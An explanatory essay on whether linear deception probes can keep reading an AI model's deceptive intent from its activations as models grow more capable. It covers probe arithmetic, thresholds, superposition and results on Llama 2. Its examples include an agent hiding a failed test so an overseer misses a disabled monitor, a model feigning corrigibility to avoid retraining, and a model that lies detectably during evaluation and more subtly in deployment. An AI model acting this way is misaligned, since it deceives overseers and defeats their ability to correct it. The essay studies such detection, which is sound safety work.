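# Whether deceptive intent stays linearly readable as AI models become more capable

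## What it means to read intent from a model's activations

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses an AI model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to estimate whether the model is trying to mislead someone. Most probes researchers have tried are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. They often work well on simple tests, but it is an open question whether they will keep working as models become more capable. This matters because behaviour alone may not show whether a model really accepts human control.

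*Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it goes along with whatever its makers see as a correction, such as retraining it or shutting it down. Developers can try to train a model to be corrigible, but the model might only learn to appear so. According to Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), this can happen because training may instil the intended goal only in part, and most goals are better served if the model keeps pursuing them, which gives it an incentive to avoid further updates. It could avoid them by looking cooperative whenever overseers (the people or systems that monitor, correct or shut down the model) are checking. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore requires a corrigible agent to have no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive its operators, as well as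 to cooperate with them.

A model that accepts correction and a model that feigns acceptance could give the same answers on every test. An internal sign of planning against overseers would let auditors tell them apart. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), if a deception detector gave any signal at all, developers could use it to raise an alert during safety evaluations or in deployment, or build it into training to make deception rarer.

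### Falsehoods, lies, intentions and plans

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose a coding agent tells an overseer that its change passed all the tests when one failed. If the agent misread the log, its answer is false but not a lie, and its activations hold no concealed knowledge for a probe to find. If it registered the failure and said the tests passed anyway, it lied. By the same definition, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. Fine-tuning may have changed the belief, or may have taught the model to make the claim by reflex, without any sense that it is false.

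Deceptive intent depends on the answer's purpose. The agent has it if it answers yes in order to make the overseer believe that the tests passed. It can lie without this aim, as when a user asks it to play a careless programmer in a comedy sketch. It can also mislead the overseer with a true statement, such as "I ran the whole test suite." A plan to undermine overseers adds a further purpose. For example, the agent might hide the failed test to keep the overseer from inspecting the change and finding that it switches off a monitor.

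Most experiments test either prompted lying, where researchers instruct or pressure the model to say something false, or trained-in lying, where fine-tuning has taught it to do so without instruction. Researchers use lies partly because they are easier to label than plans against overseers. Cooney and colleagues, for example, built their prompted test from trivia questions and kept only those the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is decent evidence that its later false answers were lies rather than mistakes. There is no equally simple check for a plan against overseers, and Cooney and colleagues say the field has no examples of highly capable misaligned models to test on.

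A lie detector could still help against such a plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that an auditor ask the model follow-up questions and check whether the detector flags the model's answers as known falsehoods. The detector would then need to respond when the model denies a hidden aim, even if its designers could validate it only on wrong answers to trivia.

### Activations and the residual stream

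A language model works on tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software splits a text. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use,

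hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the token's list of numbers after layer l. The term aₗ comes from the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and fₗ comes from the feed-forward step, which processes each token further on its own. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

Activations encode features. Rai and colleagues give the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Deceptive intent would be a less straightforward feature, since it concerns the model's own state and no single input word indicates it.

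### A linear probe worked by hand

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability:

probability = σ(w·h + b)

The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight in w and sums the results. The constant b shifts the sum up or down, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The list of weights w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h extends along it.

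Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the example below uses three to show the arithmetic, with two honest responses and two deceptive ones. The average honest activation is (1, 0.5, 1.5) and the average deceptive one is (1, 2.5, 0.5). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives a simple choice of weights, w = (0, 2, −1). Setting b = −2 puts the zero point halfway between the two averages.

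| Response | Activation h | w·h + b | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (2, 0, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Honest 2 | (0, 1, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Deceptive 1 | (2, 3, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Deceptive 2 | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |

The first number has a weight of zero because its values are 2 and 0 in both the honest and the deceptive responses. Instead of a difference of averages, many deception probes use logistic regression, which finds the w and b whose probabilities best fit the labels. The finished probe has the same form.

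In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a common method to label a probe's training data. They take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and feed it to the model twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the residual stream at one layer and drop the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the finished sentence is true. The probe is then trained to distinguish which instruction came before the statement. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes such instruction pairs as the standard training data for deception probes.

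### Ranking cases and raising alarms

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Suppose a probe gives four new honest responses scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and four new deceptive ones scores of 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. It ranks 15 of the 16 honest-deceptive pairs correctly, missing only the pair where the deceptive response scores 0.40 and the honest one 0.50. Its AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

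AUROC involves no threshold, but an alarm needs one. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest responses that pass. The same eight scores give very different results as the threshold moves:

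| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.875 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

In deployment nobody has the eight labels, so the threshold must come from other data. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary harmless responses and pick the score that only 1% of them exceed. If those responses score high for reasons unrelated to deception, the threshold may be set at 0.80. The detector then flags none of the eight responses, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, although it still ranks fifteen of the sixteen pairs correctly.

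Cooney and colleagues tested the probe design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, setting its threshold to flag 1% of answers in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and replies. On models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, the median AUROC was 0.75 and the median balanced accuracy was 0.52. The probes ranked deceptive answers above honest ones less reliably than on prompted lying, where the same design reached an AUROC of 0.91. But if honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so the choice of threshold probably explains part of the low accuracy.

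Small choices in setting the threshold can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their detector caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the detector judged each whole response by its average token score. Correcting the mismatch lowered the share caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Setting thresholds is also difficult for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may produce a very different false positive rate on prompts from real users.

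A high AUROC with a low balanced accuracy means that the signal is in the activations and a better threshold would recover some of it. But an auditor would need labelled cases from the new setting to find that threshold, and there are none for plans against overseers.

### Four claims in one phrase

The claim that deceptive intent is "linearly readable" combines four separate claims, and people often treat evidence for one as if it supported the others.

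The most basic assumption is that the model represents its intent somewhere in its activations, and this could be false. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. An observer might call some of the replies strategic deception, but the table's internals would contain no pattern common to them. No real language model works this way, but the example shows that deceptive behaviour can occur without a shared internal cause. A probe needs some shared cause to detect deception it was not trained on.

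The linear representation hypothesis adds the claim that the representation lies along a direction. Suppose that in the toy case the second number were middling for honest responses and either much higher or much lower for deceptive ones. The number would contain all the information needed to tell them apart, but no weighted sum of it with a single cut-off could separate them.

A probe trained on the available examples may learn a different direction even where a suitable one exists. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same kind of deception, it scored an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A probe trained on the standard instruction pair averaged 0.689 across the ten. Some direction therefore separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly in nearly every dataset, but training on the usual examples did not find it. The high scores may partly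 reflect something other than deception, because a probe trained and tested on one dataset can use any regularity that happens to accompany deception there.

Labels are one source of error. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe trained on instruction pairs learns the label "the instruction was deceptive", not "the model lied". If a model lies in 10% of cases under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, with equal numbers of each, the label matches what the model did in only three cases out of four. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for other properties that probes might pick up instead of truth. In one test they asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Many probes tracked compliance with instructions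 or how likely the response was, and all eight of the earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. It is just as easy to misread a probe's failure, because the information may still be in the activations, along a direction that the probe's training didn't pick out.

The last claim is that all this holds in a more capable model. The method for training a probe has to carry over, but nobody expects the probe's weights to, since each network has its own activation space. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model they studied. Their comparison across models of different capability covers only prompted lying, and they leave open whether its trend extends to trained-in lying. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable model might recognise that someone is evaluating a lie detector, lie in ways that are easy to catch, and keep subtler methods for deployment, which would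 invalidate the measurement. To their knowledge, nobody has yet studied this directly for lie detection.

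## Why a concept may be stored as a direction

A linear probe can find deceptive intent only if the model's activations represent it along a direction. Researchers keep finding directions that match recognisable concepts, even though engineers don't design networks to store them this way. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts its data well, and many internal arrangements of the same information could achieve that. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. They took the list for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got a result close to the list for "queen", suggesting that one direction represented gender.

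Results like this depend heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

### A strong form and a weak form

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store features as directions. Lee and colleagues adopt Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses lie along directions, and a weak form, in which some do.

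The strong form, that all concepts are stored as directions, is false. Researchers have found several counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues point out that counterexamples can't refute the weak form, that some concepts are stored as directions, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". But we can't infer from the weak form whether deceptive intent is stored as a direction.

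Both forms rest on the same picture of an activation, as a sum of directions weighted by how strongly each feature is present:

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₘvₘ

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simpler version without strengths, in which the activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present.

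The strengths can depend on the text in very complicated ways. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from strengths to activation is linear. A model might need dozens of layers to work out that a failed test would alarm its overseer and that hiding the failure would help, but the hypothesis concerns only how the model stores the result.

### Why training might favour directions

The main argument is that if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with a single dot product. Both the attention step and the feed-forward step begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices of learned weights, which amounts to taking many dot products at once. Elhage and colleagues argue that the model could not pick out the feature in one step if it stored the feature non-linearly.

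A coding agent that hides a failed test has to leave the failure out of its summary, quote only harmless lines of the log, and answer follow-up questions consistently. If a record of the concealment lies along a direction, the weights behind each step can read it directly. Each step would need extra layers to decode the record if it were stored nonlinearly.

This argument is about efficiency and doesn't rule out other codes. Elhage and colleagues give an example of a non-linear code that works when a network can use several layers for it, and they describe it as an intuition that such codes are generally inefficient. Lee and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that networks tend to rely on information they can retrieve efficiently, and call it largely speculative.

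Normalisation may be another reason concepts are stored as directions. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) come out the same. This removes any information stored in overall length but preserves direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives this as a possible reason for linear features, crediting Krasheninnikov and Krueger. However, rescaling preserves a circle just as well as a line. The paper also cites work suggesting that, as models grow and track more concepts, normalisation can cause several features to share a direction or spread over curved surfaces.

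There is a more mathematical argument for the last layer. A language model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h with a vector u for that token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The log of the odds between two candidates is therefore linear in the activation:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

According to Lee and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that training with this kind of output promotes linear structure, but the proof covers only the last layer. Probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle of the network, and nobody has a settled explanation for why. A broad study that included sycophancy and truthfulness got its best results at layer 15 of 28. The last layer is also a poor place to look for intent. The formula guarantees that the choice between "passed" and "failed" is linear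 there, but an agent that misread the log makes the same choice as one that is lying.

The remaining argument comes from experiments that change activations. A probe can show that a feature is extractable from a model's activations, but the model might never use it. Lee and colleagues treat extraction and use as separate claims, and showing use requires an intervention. In one case they describe, Templeton and colleagues amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and the model began writing about the bridge.

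Interventions aren't always reliable. Braun tested them on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model. He built each direction from the average difference between pairs of examples, one showing the behaviour and one not. The interventions were more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the resulting direction. He suggests that they failed when a single direction was too crude an approximation of the behaviour.

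For a deception detector, a successful intervention is stronger evidence than a high probe score. If pushing activations along a direction makes a model more or less deceptive, the deception probably depends on something the direction represents, and the direction is less likely to reflect only the wording of the test prompts.

### More features than dimensions

A residual stream has a few thousand numbers per token, so at most that many directions can be mutually perpendicular. A model trained on much of the internet presumably tracks far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks fit them in by superposition, storing features along directions that are not quite perpendicular. The idea had appeared in earlier work, but they knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a neural network before theirs.

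In one experiment they trained a tiny network to squeeze five features of different importance into two numbers and then recover them. The recovery step ended with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. They varied how often the features were absent:

| How often each feature is absent | What the network stored |
|---|---|
| Rarely | The two most important features, at right angles; the other three were lost |
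| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

Storing five features in a pentagon makes their readings less accurate. Each direction is 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two. If one feature is present at strength 1, dot products with the five directions give 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, but the neighbours still read 0.31 even though they are absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present at strength 1, its reading rises to 0.62. When features are usually absent, this rarely happens, and the network does better to store five features imperfectly than two perfectly.

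Superposition is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, since every feature still has a direction. It may also explain why many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so why a probe needs to weigh all the numbers in an activation together. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour generalises to real networks.

### How much noise other features add

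Interference is much weaker in thousands of dimensions than in two, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The estimate below is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. It assumes that features have random, unrelated directions and that the probe uses the feature's own direction as its weights.

In d dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose 100 other features are present, each at strength 1. Each adds a small positive or negative amount to the probe's reading. These amounts partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, reaching √100/64, or about 0.16. If the feature the probe is meant to detect is present at strength 1, it raises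 the reading by about 6.4 times that standard deviation.

In general the noise is √(k/d), where k is the number of other features active at once.

| Dimensions | Other features active at once | Noise | Signal of strength 1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 0.08 | 12.8 |
| 16,384 | 400 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| 16,384 | 1,600 | 0.31 | 3.2 |

Quadrupling the width halves the noise if the number of active features stays the same. If that number also quadruples, the noise doesn't change, and if it grows faster, the wider model is harder to read. The total number of features the model can represent is not in the formula. Whether scale helps a probe therefore depends partly on how many features are active at one token in a more capable model, which this calculation can't determine.

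A weaker signal also leads to more false alarms. In the first row, an alarm set halfway between 0 and 1 would go off by chance on about 0.07% of honest activations. If deceptive intent had a strength of only 0.25, an alarm set halfway between 0 and 0.25 would go off on about 21% of them.

Averaging a probe's scores over many tokens would reduce noise that changes from token to token, but it would not remove interference from a feature that stays active throughout the response. Real features are also not random. Fiction, persuasion and secrecy often accompany deception, and a model might store them in related directions. In that case, their contributions to the probe's score would add up instead of cancelling.

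### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

A feature can have its own direction without a linear probe being able to read it, though researchers often assume otherwise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear representation and linear access are different properties. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the formula above. Linear access means that, for some weights w, w·h equals the feature's strength to within a small error.

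Suppose a model stores deceptive intent along the direction (1, 0) and fiction along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions overlap.

| Response | Activation | Reading with weights (1, 0) | Reading with weights (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest story | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lie outside fiction | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Lie inside a story | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

A probe that uses the direction in which deceptive intent is stored also gives honest stories a high score, because that direction overlaps with the one for fiction. A second probe, tilted away from the fiction direction, reads deceptive intent exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that accurate reading requires a feature's probe weights to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features. Two features can have almost the same storage direction and still be read separately, although this requires longer vectors.

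To train a deception probe, researchers can subtract the average activation on honest examples from the average on deceptive ones. The result estimates the direction in which the model stores deception, provided the two groups are balanced in every other respect. Logistic regression can learn to correct for an interfering feature, but only if that feature varies in the training data. For example, a probe trained on data without fiction cannot learn to correct for it.

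With two features and two dimensions, a suitable tilt always exists. With more features than dimensions, no tilt removes every overlap, and Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a model then needs. Let m be the number of features it can store and k the largest number present at once. Leaving out constant factors, their results compare as follows:

| Way of reading | Dimensions | Example with m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
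|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | k log(m/k) are enough | about 900 |
| Linear | k² log m are enough | about 138,000 |
| Linear | (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary | about 20,000 |

Because the constants are missing, the table shows how the requirements grow, but the figures in its last column are not estimates of how wide a real model must be. Doubling the number of features present at once roughly doubles the dimensions the non-linear reader needs and roughly quadruples those the linear reader needs. The total number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so either reader can handle a very large total if few features are present at once.

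The k² comes from guarding against the worst case. In the noise calculation, 100 overlaps of 1/64 mostly cancelled and left 0.16. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to 100/64, or 1.56, and exceed a signal of strength 1. The error is guaranteed to stay below ε only if each overlap is smaller than ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√d, so d has to grow with the square of k. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement does much better. With too few dimensions, at least one probe must overlap noticeably with so many features that k of them push its reading the same way.

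The non-linear reader avoids this by estimating all the features together. It searches for the set of feature strengths with the smallest total that would produce the observed activation, which can show that a high reading is the combined effect of other features. A linear probe cannot do this. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies when the probe also has a threshold and a squashing function such as σ, as most deception probes do.

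The bounds apply when every feature must be readable in every possible combination, so they don't show that deceptive intent will become unreadable. A model could easily keep one feature readable while others become harder to read. The bounds do show that a linear probe can fail on information that is fully present and stored along a direction. An overseer could still recover that information with a non-linear probe, but the model's next layer would also have trouble using it, because that layer starts with dot products too. Features the model often needs are therefore somewhat protected from being lost in the noise.

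### Why one linear feature does not vouch for another

Sentiment, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places have linear representations in at least some language models. Lee and colleagues argue that these findings can't simply be pooled as evidence for linear methods in general. A testable claim has to name the model, layer, feature and data, and evidence for one combination doesn't establish the claim for another.

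Whether a concept appears to be stored linearly can depend on how it is defined. Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Linear probes were 99% accurate at identifying whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white disc. The lower accuracy had looked like evidence for a non-linear code until the researchers tried the other definition. Similarly, a model might track "what this person must not find out" and have no direction that matches an overseer's label of "deceptive".

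Features with similar names can also differ. Lee and colleagues note that one study of "gender" compared words such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. They also list linear findings for truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of Llama 2, and for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show that deceptive intent is stored as a direction too. A direction for false statements would not detect an agent that misleads its overseer with a true statement, and a direction for deception as a topic might respond to a spy novel even if the model reading it had no intent to deceive.

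Comparing models is also difficult because there are several definitions of when two representations count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which definition they use. For example, Elhage and colleagues observe that one could apply a reversible linear map to a model's word embeddings and undo it in the next set of weights. The model would behave exactly as before and a newly trained linear probe would still work, but the angles between directions could be completely different.

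Within a single model, a concept may have one direction in trivia questions and another in coding tasks. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this with the cosine similarity α between a concept's directions in two settings, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then estimate how often a probe trained in the first setting goes wrong in the second:

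error ≈ Φ(−α · s / 2σ)

Here s is the distance between the two groups' averages in the new setting, σ is the spread of the probe's scores there, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s/2σ is 3, the probe misclassifies about 0.1% of cases when α = 1, about 4% when α = 0.6, and about 27% when α = 0.2. The two groups are equally well separated in all three cases, and only the angle differs. The formula also assumes that someone has re-centred the cut-off for the new setting, which an overseer without labelled examples cannot do.

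Yang and colleagues derive what sets α at the end of training in a simplified network with no non-linear steps and two yes-or-no concepts. Applied to deception, their result turns on how far the effect of lying depends on the setting. Let ν be the size of the setting-specific part of the effect divided by the size of the shared part, measured once in the network's inputs (νₓ) and once in the outputs it has to produce (νᵧ). Then

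α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If both ratios are 1/4, α is 0.6. α would be much lower if lying about a test log and lying about geography required completely different outputs and also had little in common in their inputs.

Real networks have non-linear steps, and Yang and colleagues prove that two common kinds generally weaken the alignment. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, by removing the non-linearity from one feed-forward block. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tested, such as English to Spanish, but the accuracy of transferred probes rose by only about one percentage point on average.

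### Rare in training but useful to many steps

These arguments conflict for deceptive intent. Plans against overseers are probably rare in a model's training, which makes a clean direction less likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. But training does not reward a model for representing a feature just because the feature matters to overseers. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, a feature was important if losing it hurt the network's own performance, and the least important features got no direction unless the features were sparse enough.

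Some evidence about rarity comes from real models. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as country to capital and company to chief executive. Relations whose terms often appeared together in the training data tended to have linear representations, while those whose terms seldom did tended not to. Earlier work had found the same contrast between these two relations, even though the models had learned both well. The link to frequency is only a correlation, and it concerns facts about the world. Still, these results show that a model can learn something well without storing it in a form that a linear reader can use.

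A simple record of deceptive intent can still be useful to a model, but how useful depends on the kind of deception. In prompted lying, the model has to follow an instruction to deceive throughout its answer, so a simple, persistent record of that instruction helps at many steps. A model trained to lie may instead produce the false answer automatically, in which case no later step needs a record of intent. Cooney and colleagues' probes were better at ranking prompted lies than trained-in ones, which fits this account, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

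A real plan to undermine overseers would look more like prompted lying in this respect. The model would have to remember what to hide and from whom, and stay consistent over many steps, so a form that later layers can read easily would be useful. But those steps may need only specific details, such as which log line to leave out or which question to deflect. The ease of reading a direction is a reason to expect directions for whatever the later steps use. It is a much weaker reason to expect a general marker of deceptive intent that looks the same in every plan, which an overseer's probe would have to find.

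## Whether larger models form clearer concepts

Larger models might develop a clear marker of deceptive intent even if small ones have none. In 2019, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led a team at OpenAI, thought that stronger models tend to form clearer concepts, up to a point. Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), cautioning that the post was his own interpretation. Olah commented that it was a "pretty accurate description".

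### From confused concepts to alien ones

Olah suggested that as models get stronger, they become harder to read, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models are easy to read. Linear regression, for example, gives each input one coefficient. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they can't express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Even stronger models can express the proper concepts, and they become easier to read until about human level. Beyond that, Olah guessed, their concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people.

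If the curve is right, a mid-sized model might have only unconnected cues that tend to accompany deception, such as evasive wording or secrecy. A stronger model might have one concept that covers them all, which a probe could find from a few examples. A model past human level might use concepts that match none of an overseer's labels.

The evidence for the rising part came from image classifiers. Olah had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan called this kind of evidence weak, because nobody had worked out how the networks build their apparently human-like concepts. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. Neuroscientists, for instance, struggle to recover familiar human concepts from the brain's wiring.

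Hubinger doubted the final fall in readability because he thought it assumed an unaided human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants, he thought readability might keep rising or level off. Olah was also fairly hopeful about this stage. He expected AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, to have concepts that Go players lack but could learn with increasing effort. Unfamiliar concepts are less of a problem for a probe than for a human reader, because nobody has to understand the concept a probe picks out. But a probe still needs labelled examples, which are missing for plans against overseers.

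Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that language models don't follow the curve. The forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* quotes him as saying that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah had found with images. The post suggests that large language models might still be in the valley. That reply makes the curve hard to refute, because any model that is hard to read can be placed in the valley and any that is easy to read can be placed on a peak.

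Olah answered that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He did think some image models became harder to understand and then easier. A network with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to read, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, AlexNet is easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. But he listed other possible explanations besides confused concepts: the smaller networks might have overfitted their data, the larger ones might use less superposition, or the pattern might be peculiar to vision. He thought superposition was the main source of difficulty in language models. If so, the curve has limited relevance to linear probes, which don't rely on single neurons.

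Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the image-model claim systematically in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a network and asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the reference images were real photographs, and neither larger models nor larger training sets improved their accuracy. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

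The study didn't include AlexNet, so Olah's original comparison may still hold, but the improvement doesn't seem to have continued past InceptionV1. The study also measured only single units, and a concept could become clearer as a direction even if the units that make it up become more mixed.

### Truth in three sizes of Llama 2

The best-known evidence from language models is about truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave simple true and false statements to versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream near the end of each statement and looked for the directions along which the activations varied most.

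One set of statements had the form "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another used "smaller" instead. In the 7B model, the activations clustered by surface details, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones within each set, but in opposite directions, so a probe that used the direction for "larger" would label true "smaller" statements as false and false ones as true. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both sets.

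Marks and Tegmark suggest that the less general directions represent features that correlate with truth in only some kinds of statement. For example, a feature for close association would be active on both "The city of Beijing is in China", which is true, and "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn this feature and appear very accurate until it was tested on negations.

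Probes also transferred better between topics in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on the number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words with each of three training methods.

They then checked whether the models use these directions. They gave a model a false statement about a Spanish word, pushed its activations along the probe's direction, and measured how far its answer moved from "false" towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled the false statement "true" as confidently as it labels a true one.

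| Statements used to find the direction | How the direction was found | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| City locations and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| City locations and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text, with no facts | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.68 |

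The directions mostly had more effect in the larger model, but the gain depended on the method. When the direction was computed as a difference of averages on city statements, it had as much effect in the 13B model as in the 70B one. The last row fits the theory poorly, since a direction learned from likely and unlikely text worked almost as well as the truth directions. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones. Truth and likelihood diverge in other statements, and probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on some of them.

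A model's size may affect how prominent and general its truth direction is more than whether it has one. Within the 13B model, the directions for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then became perpendicular, and aligned in later layers. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) produced a linear separation of true from false in a one-layer toy transformer. In their training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the rest of the text.

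Tracking whether a writer is reliable helps a model predict that writer's text, but representing the model's own intent to deceive has no comparable benefit, because the model is only predicting what other people wrote.

Marks and Tegmark also deliberately left deception out of their definition of truth. If someone asks a model for a wrong answer and it replies that Paris is in Egypt, they count that as compliance and exclude it. Their result therefore covers one part of a lie, a record that the statement is false, which a model would also have when reading someone else's false claim.

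The evidence on size comes from three models in one family, and the largest dates from 2023. Later work has tested the effect of size more directly by measuring how the scores of deception detectors change with model size.

### One concept across several languages

The forum post that quotes Nanda suggests, as an example of a clearer concept, that a larger model would represent "cheese" and "fromage" as having the same meaning, while a small model might not. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

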